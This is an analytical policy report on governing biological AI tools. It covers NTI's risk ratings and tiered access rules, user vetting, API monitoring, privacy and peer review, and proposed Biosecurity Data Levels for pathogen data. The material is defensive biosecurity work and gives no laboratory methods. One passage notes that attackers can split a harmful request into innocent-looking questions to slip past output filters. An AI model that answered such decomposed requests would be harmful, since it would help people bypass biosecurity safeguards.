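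*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) argues that researchers have paid too much attention to capabilities in the abstract. It recommends studying the whole chain, including how someone would make and deploy what a tool designs, and comparing the tool with what people can already do using existing tools and the internet. A model might perform very well on a worrying task and still add almost no risk, because a free tool already does it just as well. NTI's misuse scenarios don't require this comparison, although the risk factor for new experimental data partly addresses it.

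*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* notes that researchers disagree about how much biological tools contribute to real-world risk and that few robust models of biological risk exist. Developers need better evidence, but they still have good reason to use capability ratings in the meantime. A developer can find out what a model does much more easily than how a hypothetical attacker would behave. Waiting for reliable estimates of how likely misuse is would mean releasing many tools without any assessment.

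The likelihood of harm can also change while the tool stays the same. Zakaria warns that the risk changes fundamentally when someone connects a biological tool to a general-purpose AI system that can plan, or builds it into an agent that automates repeated design work. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, already counts the components of increasingly automated workflows as biological tools. A developer may have given a tool a low rating partly because it was hard to use, but that reasoning no longer works if an agent can operate the tool for a beginner. Developers who count difficulty of use as a protection should record that assumption and revisit the rating as agents improve.

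### What follows from withholding the names of rated tools

The Index doesn't name the 57 tools. *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* (Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues, 2026) interprets this as a deliberate way to avoid an information hazard. An attacker could use a public list of Red tools to decide where to look, and could simply download some of them, since 8 of the 13 are fully open source. RAND researchers have also written more general guidance on when to limit the disclosure of biosecurity findings, presented as an oversight framework and toolkit in *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues).

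Because the names are withheld, outside experts can't check whether a particular rating is reasonable, and a developer can't look up a similar tool to see how the researchers scored it. The developer of a Red tool also won't learn of the rating from the published Index, so they have no reason to act on it unless someone tells them privately.

This affected later research by Manlangit and colleagues, who set out during a hackathon in April 2026 to find which American and British rules apply to protein engineering tools, the category in which the Index found the most cases needing immediate action. Because they didn't know which tools the Index had rated, they made a substitute list from Epoch AI's data. They started with 361 protein engineering models, worked out the country of origin for 103 of them, and linked 42 to American institutions and 11 to British ones. But the list left out ESM-2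 and ESM3, which the data classed as general-purpose models, and ProteinMPNN, another influential tool, which wasn't in the data. The group couldn't tell how closely their list matched the one in the Index.

RAND's planned Risk Index Observatory would divide its information similarly. Its public website would have summaries and charts, while only trusted government users could see more detailed assessments. This would help officials who want to contact developers or commission tests, but it would be of little help to scientists who have to apply the method to their own work.

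A partial solution would be to publish full ratings for some of the 29 tools that needed no immediate action, along with invented examples for the Red and Amber ratings. Developers could then see the reasoning behind the ratings without receiving a list of dangerous tools. The biosecurity statements repository instead names tools and records what their developers have done about biosecurity. For AlphaFold3, it lists a public statement on dual-use risk, consultation with experts and the wider community, and evaluations. This information is less hazardous to publish because it doesn't rank the tools by how useful they would be to an attacker.

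### Can a small laboratory do this without biosecurity experts?

Carter and Butchello say a full risk assessment should draw on knowledge of how people develop biological weapons and where they get stuck, what other resources they could combine with the tool, and what different kinds of attackers want and can do. Ideally, biosecurity experts would take part. Carter and Butchello recognize that many developers have neither the contacts nor the money for this, and they offer the scenarios, risk factors and examples as a substitute. Some well-resourced developers have assessed their own tools, but those assessments were ad hoc and too specific to be much use to anyone else.

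A small laboratory can answer some of the questions better than any outsider, such as where its data came from, whether experiments have confirmed the model's predictions, and how well the model works on unfamiliar organisms. It will struggle to judge the misuse scenarios, because that requires knowing what would help an attacker. An inexperienced team might overlook a harmful use that a specialist would spot immediately, or restrict a harmless tool because its training data included a virus whose name sounds dangerous.

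The laboratory also benefits from a low rating, which lets it release the model openly. Open release brings users and citations and satisfies journals that expect to see the code. A high rating means more work and fewer users, so even an honest team may find the arguments for Level 1 more persuasive than they should be.

It makes sense for the laboratory to answer the factual questions and rule out the clearly low-risk cases itself, then ask for help with the rest. Developers shouldn't need a biosecurity consultant for a model that predicts the stability of industrial enzymes, but they should get an outside opinion on a model trained on new data from a dangerous pathogen, however confident they are. This would keep the demand for experts manageable, since Carter and Butchello expect fewer tools at Levels 3 and 4 than at the lower levels. One funder, CEPI, already combines self-assessment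 with outside review. Applicants rate their own tools in its *AI tool risk identification* (2026), and CEPI staff then review the answers.

*Developing a Risk-Scoring Tool for Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Design*, a February 2026 report by RAND's Adeline E. Williams and others, presents a method for scoring the risks of using AI to modify selected capabilities of viruses. The method is much narrower than the Index, which also covers toxins, small molecules and laboratory automation. With the Index, a developer starts from a tool and considers what someone could do with it, whereas the scoring method starts from a particular use of AI. That could suit the hypothetical vaccine team, whose concerns all involve one virus family, but it would be of little help to the developer of a general protein model with hundreds of possible uses.

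The Risk Index Observatory is meant to serve a wider range of developers. Eventually, automated web searches would find new tools soon after they appeared, and a language model specialized in the subject would analyze their technical descriptions to help experts decide which to review first. This could keep ratings up to date, but the system would depend on developers' own descriptions, and a vague description could hide an important capability.

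RAND's planned calculator would take a model's characteristics and the developer's release plans, and return a risk estimate with suggestions for voluntary safeguards. Including release plans could be especially useful because a team could compare an open release with an API before committing to either. But the estimate would again mix the model's capability with its availability, unless the calculator showed the two separately.

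RAND says the calculator's results will be "calibrated", but nobody can calibrate them against real-world outcomes, because there are no known cases of misuse of biological AI tools causing real-world harm. The calculator could at best be calibrated against the judgments of experts, so a small laboratory would get an approximation of the rating RAND's specialists would have given its tool, including any mistakes they tend to make.

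## Who should get access to which tools?

In NTI's January 2026 framework, a tool's risk level determines who may download the full model and who may use it through an API. Carter and Butchello start from the principles that access should become stricter as a tool's risk rises and that developers should balance security against fair access for everyone with a legitimate use.

### The access rules

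| Risk level | Who may download the code, data and weights | Who may use the tool through an API |
|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that requires the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use the tool |

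From Level 2 up, API users only have to meet the standard for downloading a tool one level below. For example, anyone can use a Level 2 tool through an API, just as anyone can download a Level 1 tool.

The standard is lower because a developer who offers an API keeps control of the model and its safeguards. A few of the experts Carter and Butchello interviewed added that an API with basic user checks makes it harder for language models and other bots to reach the tool. These checks would not stop an AI agent working for someone who had passed them.

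However, a harmful design is just as harmful whether the user ran the model on their own computer or on the developer's servers, so the lower standard for API access makes sense only if somebody monitors how people use the tool. Carter and Butchello make API access conditional on "appropriate oversight", but acknowledge that many methods of oversight are underdeveloped. A developer who puts a Level 3 tool behind an API and never checks the logs has little justification for applying the lower standard.

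The rule for Level 2 downloads would probably affect the most researchers. Level 2 includes general protein and genome models that nobody has validated in a laboratory, even though Jaime Yassif, a senior advisor to NTI's biology program, said when NTI announced the framework that "we can apply managed access in a targeted way to the most powerful models." The framework would have people register before downloading a Level 2 model that anyone can download today. Many interviewees thought registration would reduce risk without being much of a burden, and scientists already register in a similar way to use GISAID, a database of virus genomes. Registration wouldn't keep out a determined person, but it would give the developer a record of who has the model.

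### How a developer checks users

The checks build on one another. Carter and Butchello suggest the following for each kind of user:

- For tools open to anyone, the developer checks nothing.
- For identifiable, legitimate users, the developer runs an automated check of an email address or phone number, then looks for a link to an institution or group with a legitimate interest in the tools. Evidence can include an institutional email address, membership in a relevant group or a reasonable explanation. If the institution is unfamiliar, the developer can look at its website or other public information.
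- For users who also need a reason, the developer confirms their identity with a phone or video call or a government ID. The developer also looks for a connection to the scientific community, such as publications, conference talks or an employer with a relevant mission, and checks that the user has completed training on preventing misuse, if a course exists.
- For users who need a specific project, the developer checks project plans against documents such as a grant award, confirms that the institution supports or oversees the work, and may contact a colleague who knows about it.

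Carter and Butchello adapted these checks from DNA synthesis screening. The affiliation check resembles what DNA companies do when someone orders a harmless sequence, and the stricter checks resemble what the companies do when an order matches a pathogen or toxin. For matching orders, companies often go further than NTI suggests even at Level 4, requesting documents that prove the institution is legitimate and a signed approval from its biosafety officer. Lighter checks are reasonable for software because it supplies no physical material. Carter and Butchello say a tool connected to laboratory robots may need more oversight.

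### Licenses and monitoring

A license sets out what people may do with a model after they download it. Carter and Butchello think an ordinary open-source license may be enough for Level 1. The MIT license, for example, lets anyone use, change and redistribute software if they keep the copyright notice and license text. A Level 2 license should let users share the tool only with other identifiable, legitimate users. At Levels 3 and 4, the license should forbid sharing, and the developer could require a signature instead of a click on "I agree." If the tool has built-in safeguards, the license can require users to leave them in place.

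These terms will influence a university laboratory more than someone already planning a serious crime. The developer also can't act on a breach until it finds out about it. The Level 2 terms also require users to judge whether a colleague is legitimate before sharing the model, and most scientists have no practice at this.

Carter and Butchello also mention a technical alternative, in which approved users work with the weights on protected computers but cannot copy them elsewhere. Users get much of the freedom of a download while the developer keeps the only copy. For Levels 3 and 4, this looks considerably safer than a signed promise, if the developer can pay for the computers.

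An API also lets the developer monitor how people use the tool. The simplest method is to look at the number and pattern of each person's requests and run extra checks on heavy users. The developer can also screen the content of requests, and might flag a user who asks a general-purpose tool for designs related to a high-risk pathogen. AI agents could look for worrying patterns that are harder to spot. Some APIs let users fine-tune the model on their own data, and the developer would need to monitor that too, in case it introduces new risks. After flagging a user, the developer can contact them or block the output. A few of the people Carter and Butchello consulted suggested involving law enforcement when warranted.

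The number of requests a user makes may not reveal much about whether the use is harmful. Google DeepMind's AlphaGenome, which predicts the effects of variations in DNA, had more than 3,000 users and handled about 1 million requests a day through its API, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind open-sources AlphaGenome medical research model* (2026). That is roughly 300 requests per user per day, so heavy use can be ordinary, while someone with a harmful purpose might need only a few requests. A developer would have to learn what normal use of a particular tool looks like before interpreting these counts.

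### A scientist at a small institute asks for a Level 3 tool

Suppose a scientist works on gene therapy at a small institute that few people outside her country have heard of. She wants to use a model that redesigns a common gene therapy virus to evade existing immunity, the kind of tool Carter and Butchello give as their Level 3 example. She has an ordinary medical reason, since some patients already have antibodies that can block the treatment.

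A member of an institute's staff first asks for API access. She has to be identifiable and legitimate, but she doesn't have to give a reason for her request. The developer verifies her phone number, but she has no institutional email address because the institute's staff use free email accounts. The developer can accept this explanation, confirm on the institute's website that she works there, and give her access. An automated form that accepted only university email addresses would have rejected her. One of Carter and Butchello's interviewees wanted a person to make these decisions for this sort of reason.

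Six months later she asks to download the model so she can retrain it on her own unpublished results. The developer speaks to her by video and finds two papers she wrote for a regional journal. She completes a training course, signs a license that forbids sharing, and receives the weights. From then on, the developer can't see what she does with them.

The example shows a gap in the framework. She needs a reason to download a Level 3 tool, but none of the suggested checks tests that reason. They confirm only her identity and that she is a scientist. She also doesn't have to explain why the API isn't enough, even though an API that allowed fine-tuning might have met her needs. Asking would take the developer very little effort, and the answers could make many downloads unnecessary.

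Carter and Butchello also don't say how much evidence is enough. One developer could reject the scientist for lacking an institutional email address, while another could accept a website created last week, and both could reasonably say they were following the guidance. An impostor who had bought a domain name would do better than her on the email check. It's harder to fake a publication record or pass a video call, but at Level 3 those checks apply only to downloads.

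### Making institutions vouch for their researchers

Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know Your Scientist*, would have the scientist's employer do much of the checking. They base their proposal on the rules against money laundering, under which banks verify a customer's identity before providing services and then watch for suspicious transactions. Their version has three tiers:

1. The researcher applies through an institution, which confirms her identity and role and vouches for her proposed use of the tool. The host (the organization that runs the tool) decides which institutions to trust, and is more selective when the tool is riskier. It refuses anyone on certain US government lists, such as those of sanctioned people and terrorist organizations, and anyone convicted under biological weapons laws.
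2. Software compares the tool's outputs with known pathogens and hazardous functions. If an output raises a flag and doesn't fit the user's stated purpose, the host can freeze it until a person has reviewed it.
3. The host looks for patterns that develop over time, such as repeated flags or use that doesn't match the declared research. A person reviews the evidence before the host suspends anyone.

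Users who break the rules would lose access. An institution that repeatedly vouches for people who misuse tools could lose access for its whole staff. Hosts would also share a list of the people and institutions they have excluded, to keep banned users from moving to another platform.

Institutions have some experience controlling access to dangerous materials. Under the US Federal Select Agent Program, the government decides which pathogens and toxins to regulate and assesses the people who want to handle them, while laboratories control access day to day. That program has the force of law, whereas Feldman and colleagues want tool hosts to start with voluntary controls, set through their terms of service.

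Under NTI's approach, a developer has to judge users it doesn't know, while under Feldman and colleagues' proposal, a host mostly has to judge institutions. This is less work, and a university knows much more about its own staff than a software developer does. However, the university knows less than the host about what staff do with the tool, so Feldman and colleagues leave monitoring to the host.

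### Is it better to check users or filter outputs?

Feldman and colleagues argue that output filters are a poor fit for biology because software can't reliably recognize a harmful design that resembles nothing known. It is easier to check whether a user is a real researcher with an employer who will answer for them.

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) makes a similar argument about language models. A question about which features of a viral protein antibodies recognize could come from a vaccine developer or from someone trying to make a virus evade immunity, and a filter that sees only the question cannot tell which. Users can easily lie about being vaccine developers, but an official certificate for handling dangerous pathogens is much harder to fake. Wybitul also points out that attackers can break a harmful request into innocent-looking questions, each of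 which may get through a filter. An attacker without credentials would still have trouble getting past a check on users.

These are good arguments that filters alone aren't enough, but they don't show that checking users works better, since neither paper reports a trial. *BioTIER* (2026), which presents a test of whether language models refuse risky biology requests, notes that nobody has systematically used institutional verification for AI biosecurity. It also warns that users could share their login details or impersonate someone else, and that proof of identity doesn't show what someone intends to do.

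The comparison with banking also has limits. Feldman and colleagues point out that payment systems handle enormous volumes despite the checks. This suggests that honest customers can tolerate the checks, but it is little evidence of how many criminals are stopped. Banks also have a legal duty to check their customers and long experience of what money laundering looks like, whereas hosts of biological tools have no comparable duty and no record of past misuse to learn from.

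The second tier of the proposal is an output filter, and the paper's best idea is to combine the two kinds of check. Feldman and colleagues imagine a flu vaccine researcher who generates sequences resembling viral proteins. The software flags them, a reviewer sees that they fit her project, and the researcher continues her work. If someone who had registered to study mitochondrial genomes generated the same sequences, the host would have good reason to ask questions. A filter without information about users would have to treat both cases the same way.

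Level 3 of NTI's framework doesn't require API users to give a purpose, so reviewers have little to compare flagged requests with. The developer could ask each user to describe their research in a sentence or two. The description might be false, but the user would then have to keep their requests consistent with it.

Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that their system wouldn't apply to models that people can download freely, and that a well-resourced state could set up a front institution to vouch for its own people. They also note that a genuine researcher with bad intentions could test the limits slowly enough to escape notice. They think the main benefit would be deterring people who act alone, because a real institution would be unlikely to vouch for them.

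### Does an API widen access?

Carter and Butchello say managed access can increase the number of people able to use a tool. Open weights are of little use to biologists who can't write code or don't have a powerful enough computer. Managed access through an API can give them a simple interface and the computing power they need.

AlphaGenome shows that an API can reach many scientists in a few months. Google DeepMind released it through an API in June 2025, for noncommercial research only (Avsec and Latysheva, 2025, *AlphaGenome*). It had 3,000 users by January 2026, when DeepMind released the model itself. But nobody knows how many people would have used AlphaGenome if the weights had been available from the start. Users averaged 300 requests a day, which suggests that many were running automated analyses. Those users probably already knew how to code, so they aren't the people Carter and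 Butchello have in mind.

The claim also depends on the alternative to the API. If a developer would otherwise have let only approved users download the tool, an API open to everyone is an improvement. An API compares less favorably with fully open release, because anyone can build an interface for an open model. Companies such as Neurosnap and Tamarind Bio already provide biological AI tools with user-friendly interfaces. Open release could therefore give beginners a convenient interface while still giving experts the weights.

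Under NTI's rules, the claim is most convincing at Level 2, where anybody can use the API without checks. Beginners gain a tool they can use, and experts lose only the ability to download it anonymously. At Level 3, someone with no affiliation might not get in at all, however easy the interface is to use. One participant in NTI's project also stressed that legitimate users should have free or cheap access, and an API with high fees could easily reach fewer people than a free download.

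### Researchers in poorer countries and outside institutions

Carter and Butchello acknowledge that measures of legitimacy often favor people at wealthy, established institutions over researchers at newer or less conventional ones, particularly in the Global South. This bias can arise even when developers aren't prejudiced, because a well-known university is easier to check. Several interviewees wanted flexible criteria, which would help unusual applicants if the reviewer is sympathetic. But flexibility also gives biased reviewers more discretion, so reviewers should explain each refusal in writing.

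The gene therapy scientist would have a harder time under *Know Your Scientist*. Feldman and colleagues suggest that hosts consider whether an institution has a biosafety committee, does federally funded research, has complied with rules in the past, or already has a relationship with the host. A small institute abroad might meet none of these criteria. She could ask a trusted university to sponsor her, but the university would be risking its own access for someone it barely knows. Feldman and colleagues say an institution's refusal to sponsor someone is an additional sign of risk, but in her case it might only show that she doesn't know anyone there.

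Feldman and colleagues also argue that people who have no institutional affiliation and don't do cutting-edge research have little reason to use tools capable of designing agents with pandemic potential. That is reasonable for the most dangerous tools, but it wouldn't justify denying an independent scientist access to a small protein language model. They say hosts can set a lower threshold for access to such models.

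In April 2026, OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a frontier language model for life sciences research, only to approved business customers in the United States. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), an organization must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls to prevent misuse, and restrict the model to approved users in a secure environment. Pakistan's Digital Rights Foundation objected in *Restricted Access to Advanced AI Models Raises Governance and Equity Concerns* (2026) that such arrangements raise problems of transparency, accountability and fair access. In September, OpenAI opened the program to eligible organizations around the world.

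Researchers outside the United States therefore waited about five months. The remaining conditions could still exclude a small institute that does excellent work but has no compliance staff. Developers could make such bias easier to detect by publishing how many applicants they approve and reject from each country and type of institution.

Other research programs make exceptions for unusual applicants. The All of Us Research Program, which holds health data on American volunteers, verifies researchers' identities electronically. Its *Data Access Framework* provides a manual process for people who can't use the electronic system, and those without traditional identification can petition for access. Wybitul similarly recommends manual approval for researchers in countries that don't issue the necessary certificates. These exceptions help people who lack the right documents but do little for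 those with an unknown employer, and All of Us won't consider individual researchers until their institution has signed an agreement.

CEPI will face these problems on a larger scale. It plans tiered access to the data and tools in its Pandemic Preparedness Engine, whose users will include researchers, public health officials and vaccine manufacturers around the world. It will have to vet these users without slowing the response to an outbreak.

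### Privacy

Checking users means collecting personal information, and monitoring an API means recording what users are working on. Wybitul warns that linking people's real identities to their requests creates risks of surveillance and leaks. A scientist's requests could reveal an unpublished idea to a competitor or a drug target to a rival company. One of Carter and Butchello's interviewees raised the political concern that some scientists may not want to identify themselves because their research interests could make them a target for funding cuts or intimidation.

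Wybitul proposes clear privacy policies and software that analyzes logs without exposing individual conversations. Fewer employees would then see sensitive requests, but the privacy problem would remain, because a host must be able to connect requests to a name to investigate a suspicious user. Hosts can at least delete routine logs after a fixed period and tell users in advance under what circumstances they would share information with the police.

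Someone who downloads a Level 3 tool has to prove their identity more thoroughly than an API user, but can then work without being monitored. An API user ends up revealing much more while using the tool. Companies with valuable secrets might therefore accept the stricter check and choose the download, even when API access would be safer.

### Peer review and reproducibility

Scientists need to be able to check one another's work, and they often can't do so with API access alone. A reviewer may want to examine the weights or training data. Another team may want to repeat an analysis years later with the same version of the model, but the developer could have changed it or shut it down by then.

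Researchers have successfully pushed back on these grounds. Google DeepMind initially offered AlphaFold3 only through a web server, then gave noncommercial researchers the weights after heavy criticism, according to the Belfer Center's *Deterrence by Resilience* (2026). The Belfer Center describes this as weakening protections. It could also be seen as managed access working roughly as NTI intends, since the people who needed the full model could get it without DeepMind giving it to everyone.

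Carter and Butchello recommend that developers treat peer review, reproducibility and further development as legitimate reasons for access whenever possible. A reviewer may be able to judge a new modeling technique from the code alone, but would still need the weights, or at least a way to run the model, to confirm how well it performs.

The framework doesn't explain how to protect reviewers' anonymity. Authors usually don't know who is reviewing their paper, but a developer who verified a reviewer's identity would. The journal or an independent host could verify the reviewer instead, without telling the developer the reviewer's name.

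In October 2025, *Science* published a Microsoft study of AI-redesigned toxins with restricted access to data and code, which shows that a leading journal will accept this approach. The researchers worried that publishing all the data and code would help others get past DNA screening. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* explains that they divided the material into tiers by hazard and gave it to IBBIS to distribute. Applicants must state their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. Approved users sign an agreement that includes confidentiality terms.

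Microsoft also gave IBBIS an endowment to run the program permanently, and the arrangement includes provisions for releasing material once it is no longer hazardous and for handing the program to another organization if IBBIS can't continue. Few academic laboratories could afford to fund such an endowment. The arrangement also covers materials from a single study, which are much easier to manage than a popular tool with thousands of users.

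### Who decides whether someone is legitimate

Carter and Butchello say that decisions about access will ultimately depend on the good faith of whoever makes them. The developer is the obvious choice to make them, but most developers have no training in vetting people and may find it easiest to approve colleagues they already know. A company also has a financial interest in approving customers, and perhaps in refusing competitors.

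An expert committee like the one at IBBIS avoids some of these problems because it has relevant knowledge and doesn't profit from selling the tool. But a committee can't carefully review thousands of applications, so it makes most sense for Level 4 downloads and disputed cases at Level 3. Automated registration should be enough for most people who want a Level 2 tool, as long as a person reviews the applications it rejects.

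Governments could reduce repeated checks on users. The Belfer Center wants the US National Institutes of Health to develop a standard credential for researchers who use sensitive biological data. If hosts of AI tools also accepted it, scientists would need to prove their identity and affiliation only once. Feldman and colleagues suggest that the federal government might eventually vet people who want to use the riskiest models. But an American credential may be difficult for foreign scientists to get, and some of Carter and Butchello's interviewees worried that users abroad would struggle to participate in a platform run by a US government body.

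Whoever decides on access will sometimes be wrong, and a mistake does more harm when more developers act on it. Under NTI's framework, a scientist whom one developer rejects can still apply to another. Feldman and colleagues propose a shared exclusion list, under which one host's mistake could cut her off from most of the important tools in her field. They leave appeals to each host. It would be safer to set up an independent appeals process before hosts begin sharing names, and to list only people who have misused a tool, not those who merely failed to convince a host that they were legitimate.

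## Should access to pathogen data be restricted before models are trained?

Managed access to a tool accomplishes little if anyone can train an equivalent one on public data. In February 2026, a group of mostly American and British researchers therefore proposed controlling access to some pathogen data before models are trained on it. Their scheme sorts pathogen data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) by how much it could help a model gain a dangerous capability. It covers only newly created data and leaves existing public datasets open. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke et al., 2026) gives the details, and *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black et al., 2026) makes the case to a wider audience in *Science*.

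### Why control data instead of computing power?

New laboratory data are harder to get than computing power or code, because producing them takes money, equipment and expertise. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins, senior author of the *Science* article, gave another reason to restrict data rather than models in *Bioinfohazards*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast. Academics share their models openly and build on one another's work, so she thought restricting models would be close to impossible. Controlling a small amount of data could let open sharing continue.

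The Belfer Center also describes data as a bottleneck. AlphaFold had to learn from about 150,000 protein structures before it could predict hundreds of millions more, and experts say a shortage of large, accurately labeled datasets is holding back other tools. The same shortage should hold back tools with dangerous capabilities.

### The five levels

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Main controls |
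|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not covered below | None, or optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, activity logs, download limits |
| BDL-2 | How viruses from families that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, persist in the environment or escape detection | Accredited identity, hardware security keys, watermarked data |
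| BDL-3 | What affects transmissibility, virulence, immune evasion and resistance to treatment in virus families likely to infect humans | Approval for each use, secure research environment |
| BDL-4 | What makes variants from families likely to cause human pandemics more transmissible, more virulent or better at evading immunity than known natural strains | Pre-screening, secure research environment, facial recognition |

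The BDL names imitate laboratory biosafety levels, but the two systems don't correspond. Each level generally keeps the security measures of the one below and adds more. A virus's genome sequence alone is usually BDL-1, while measurements of how changes to that genome affect the virus belong at higher levels. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that such functional data matter most, because cells and organisms are too complicated for anyone to predict a virus's behavior reliably from its genome alone.

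At BDL-3 and BDL-4, researchers would work in a "trusted research environment." They would send their code to a protected computer that holds the data, and only results that pass a check could leave. Britain's OpenSAFELY already works this way for health records. But existing environments have not handled large AI training runs, and some other proposed controls are far from ready. Identifying users by how they type takes months of recording each person, and Bloomfield and colleagues say that hiding sensitive data throughout a research project may be impossible.

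### What would change for a developer

A developer who trains only on existing public data would not have to change anything. The rules would affect developers like the hypothetical university team that improved its virus model with new laboratory measurements. Before collecting them, the lead scientist would classify the planned data, ideally with a simple official tool. An oversight committee would then review the classification by a guaranteed deadline, and the team could appeal.

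If the measurements linked variants to immune evasion, they would probably be BDL-3 or BDL-4. Another developer who wanted to train on them would have to prove their identity, explain the purpose, get approval and train inside the secure environment. Bloomfield and colleagues would bar developers from exporting the raw weights of models trained on highly hazardous data. They also mention safety evaluations to complete "before model extraction," so it isn't clear whether some models could leave the secure environment. Pannu told The Cognitive Revolution that any model trained on such data would itself need secure sharing, since an open release would defeat the purpose of restricting the data. A developer who wanted this data would have to give up on open weights from the start.

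Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules. The rules would bind privately funded scientists as well as government grantees, unlike most earlier American rules on risky research. Because secure environments are expensive, the group also wants Congress to pay for a shared platform that small laboratories could use for a fee. If Congress doesn't act, the group wants the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to write a first version of the rules.

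### Who wrote it, and what 100 scientists signed

Doni Bloomfield, a law professor at Fordham, and Allison Berke of RAND are among the two papers' first authors. Their co-authors work at institutions including Johns Hopkins, Stanford and Oxford. Open Philanthropy, which also funds CLTR, supported several of them directly or through RAND.

Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reported that more than 100 researchers had endorsed the framework. The number matches other accounts, but the researchers signed a different document, a statement on AI published after a February 2025 summit marking 50 years since the Asilomar conference on genetic engineering. It was one of a set of statements that participants called "entreaties." Each one needed at least 30 participants as authors or endorsers, according to Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, and the entreaty on AI far exceeded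 that minimum.

According to the *Science* article, the entreaty's signatories called for preventing the use of AI in "deliberately harmful applications such as bioweapons development," partly through a system of data access control. Yassif, who signed the entreaty, describes it as a call for a wide range of technical and policy measures. The signatories therefore supported controlling data in principle, but not these five levels, which came later. Four of the article's twelve authors had also joined the entreaty.

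### Does dangerous capability depend on new data?

The best evidence comes from models whose developers left viruses out of the training data. EvolutionaryScale trained ESM3 both with and without viral proteins, much like the comparison NTI had wanted as a pilot project. The version without them did noticeably worse on virus-related tasks. Pannu, who worked on the exclusion for Evo 2, told The Cognitive Revolution that the model's performance on the excluded viruses was effectively random. *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), a more independent check by Britain's AI Security Institute, found that filtering protein models' data was effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning.

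These results show that data matter a great deal, but they mostly concern viral sequences, and large sequence databases are already mostly public. Some of the researchers who wrote the proposal fine-tuned Evo 2 on sequences from human-infecting viruses, and it became better at predicting unseen viral sequences and which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity. A rule covering only new data would not stop someone from doing the same with sequences that are already online.

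The proposal's value therefore depends on whether new functional data give models abilities they can't get from existing sequences. This is plausible but much less tested. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models predict from sequences alone how well viruses will survive and reproduce, and that the levels would need revising if models can generalize this way. They call for experiments that add or remove particular datasets and measure the effect. Until someone runs them, the case for BDL-3 and BDL-4 rests largely on caution, which is reasonable because nobody can recall a dataset after publishing it. The case for restricting new BDL-1 sequences is weaker as long as similar ones remain public.

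Yassif defends the focus on new data by arguing that most of the data needed to train future models don't exist yet. She adds that trying to remove data that are already public would probably fail and could harm public health systems that rely on them.

### Is the risky portion small and easy to separate?

Pannu told The Cognitive Revolution that 99% was "a pretty good guess" for the share of data that would stay unrestricted, but that nobody has the numbers. She thought BDL-3 and BDL-4 would affect a few dozen laboratories at most, and that many of them probably limit access to their data already.

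Even if she is right, the share of data is a poor measure of how many people the rules would affect. BDL-1 includes sequences from any virus that infects animals, plants or fungi, so its rules would apply to laboratories studying crop diseases as well as those studying pandemics. The burden on each laboratory would be light, mostly registration and logging, but many laboratories could be affected.

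Drawing the boundaries is also difficult. Bloomfield and colleagues say existing American policies are too vague when they ask scientists whether an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to produce a more infectious pathogen, but the paper's own definitions of BDL-1 through BDL-4 use the same phrase. They intend the Board to replace it with objective rules that name virus families, types of data and quantities. Those rules are the hardest part of the scheme to write, and they don't exist yet.

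Sorting datasets one at a time can also miss risks that arise from combining them. In a memo, EBRC (2026), an American engineering biology consortium, warns that individually low-risk records could together reveal characteristics of a pathogen that no single database would. EBRC sees this as a reason for managed access to federal data. It also suggests that the restricted portion may have to grow. Yassif considers it an open question whether controlling only human pathogen data would be enough.

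### Would controls slow the response to an outbreak?

Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant, ongoing outbreak. A University of Virginia academic who otherwise admires the proposal questioned this exception in *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026). Researchers openly shared the first genome of the new virus on January 10, 2020, and vaccine developers were using genetic and structural data well before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. An expert panel would have had to decide whether to lift the restrictions before anyone knew how serious the outbreak was.

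The genome itself would probably have been BDL-1, so registration might have taken little time. Studies of how mutations affected infection and immune evasion could have been BDL-3 or BDL-4, where a delay would have been more serious.

An exception for outbreaks also would not help research done before one. Pannu told The Cognitive Revolution that vaccine designers knew to target the spike protein because of earlier work on the first SARS virus. Under the proposal, scientists would need timely access to such data between outbreaks. NIH committees can take months to decide on requests for human genetic data, so Bloomfield and colleagues want guaranteed deadlines and appeals. OpenSAFELY, which Britain set up in 2020, is a more encouraging precedent. It lets researchers analyze clinical data covering 95% of the population without receiving copies.

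The exception could work faster if confirmed human cases of a new virus triggered it automatically, with no panel needed. But data released during the emergency would stay public afterward, including data about a virus now known to be capable of causing a pandemic.

### Would governments coordinate?

Bloomfield and colleagues say the scheme can work in the long run only if every country with significant biological laboratories adopts similar rules. Otherwise, a dataset restricted in one country could appear openly in another.

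Pannu is hopeful because a pandemic virus makes a poor weapon for a state, which would struggle to protect its own people from it. She told The Cognitive Revolution that China has as much interest as the United States in preventing a pandemic. According to the summary of *Why Data Governance Is the Key to AI Biosecurity*, a podcast with Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield (2026), the United States could also accomplish something alone because it generates most of the high-tier data.

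The United States and China share an interest in preventing pandemics, but that doesn't guarantee they will agree about data. The Belfer Center notes that both countries increasingly treat biological data as a strategic asset, and China's National GeneBank combines a large collection with a government-controlled platform for analysis and synthesis. In January 2025, the United States restricted exports of some advanced laboratory equipment, partly to limit the data its adversaries could produce. Governments that compete this way may both keep data from terrorists, but they are less likely to agree on common rules or let each other check compliance.

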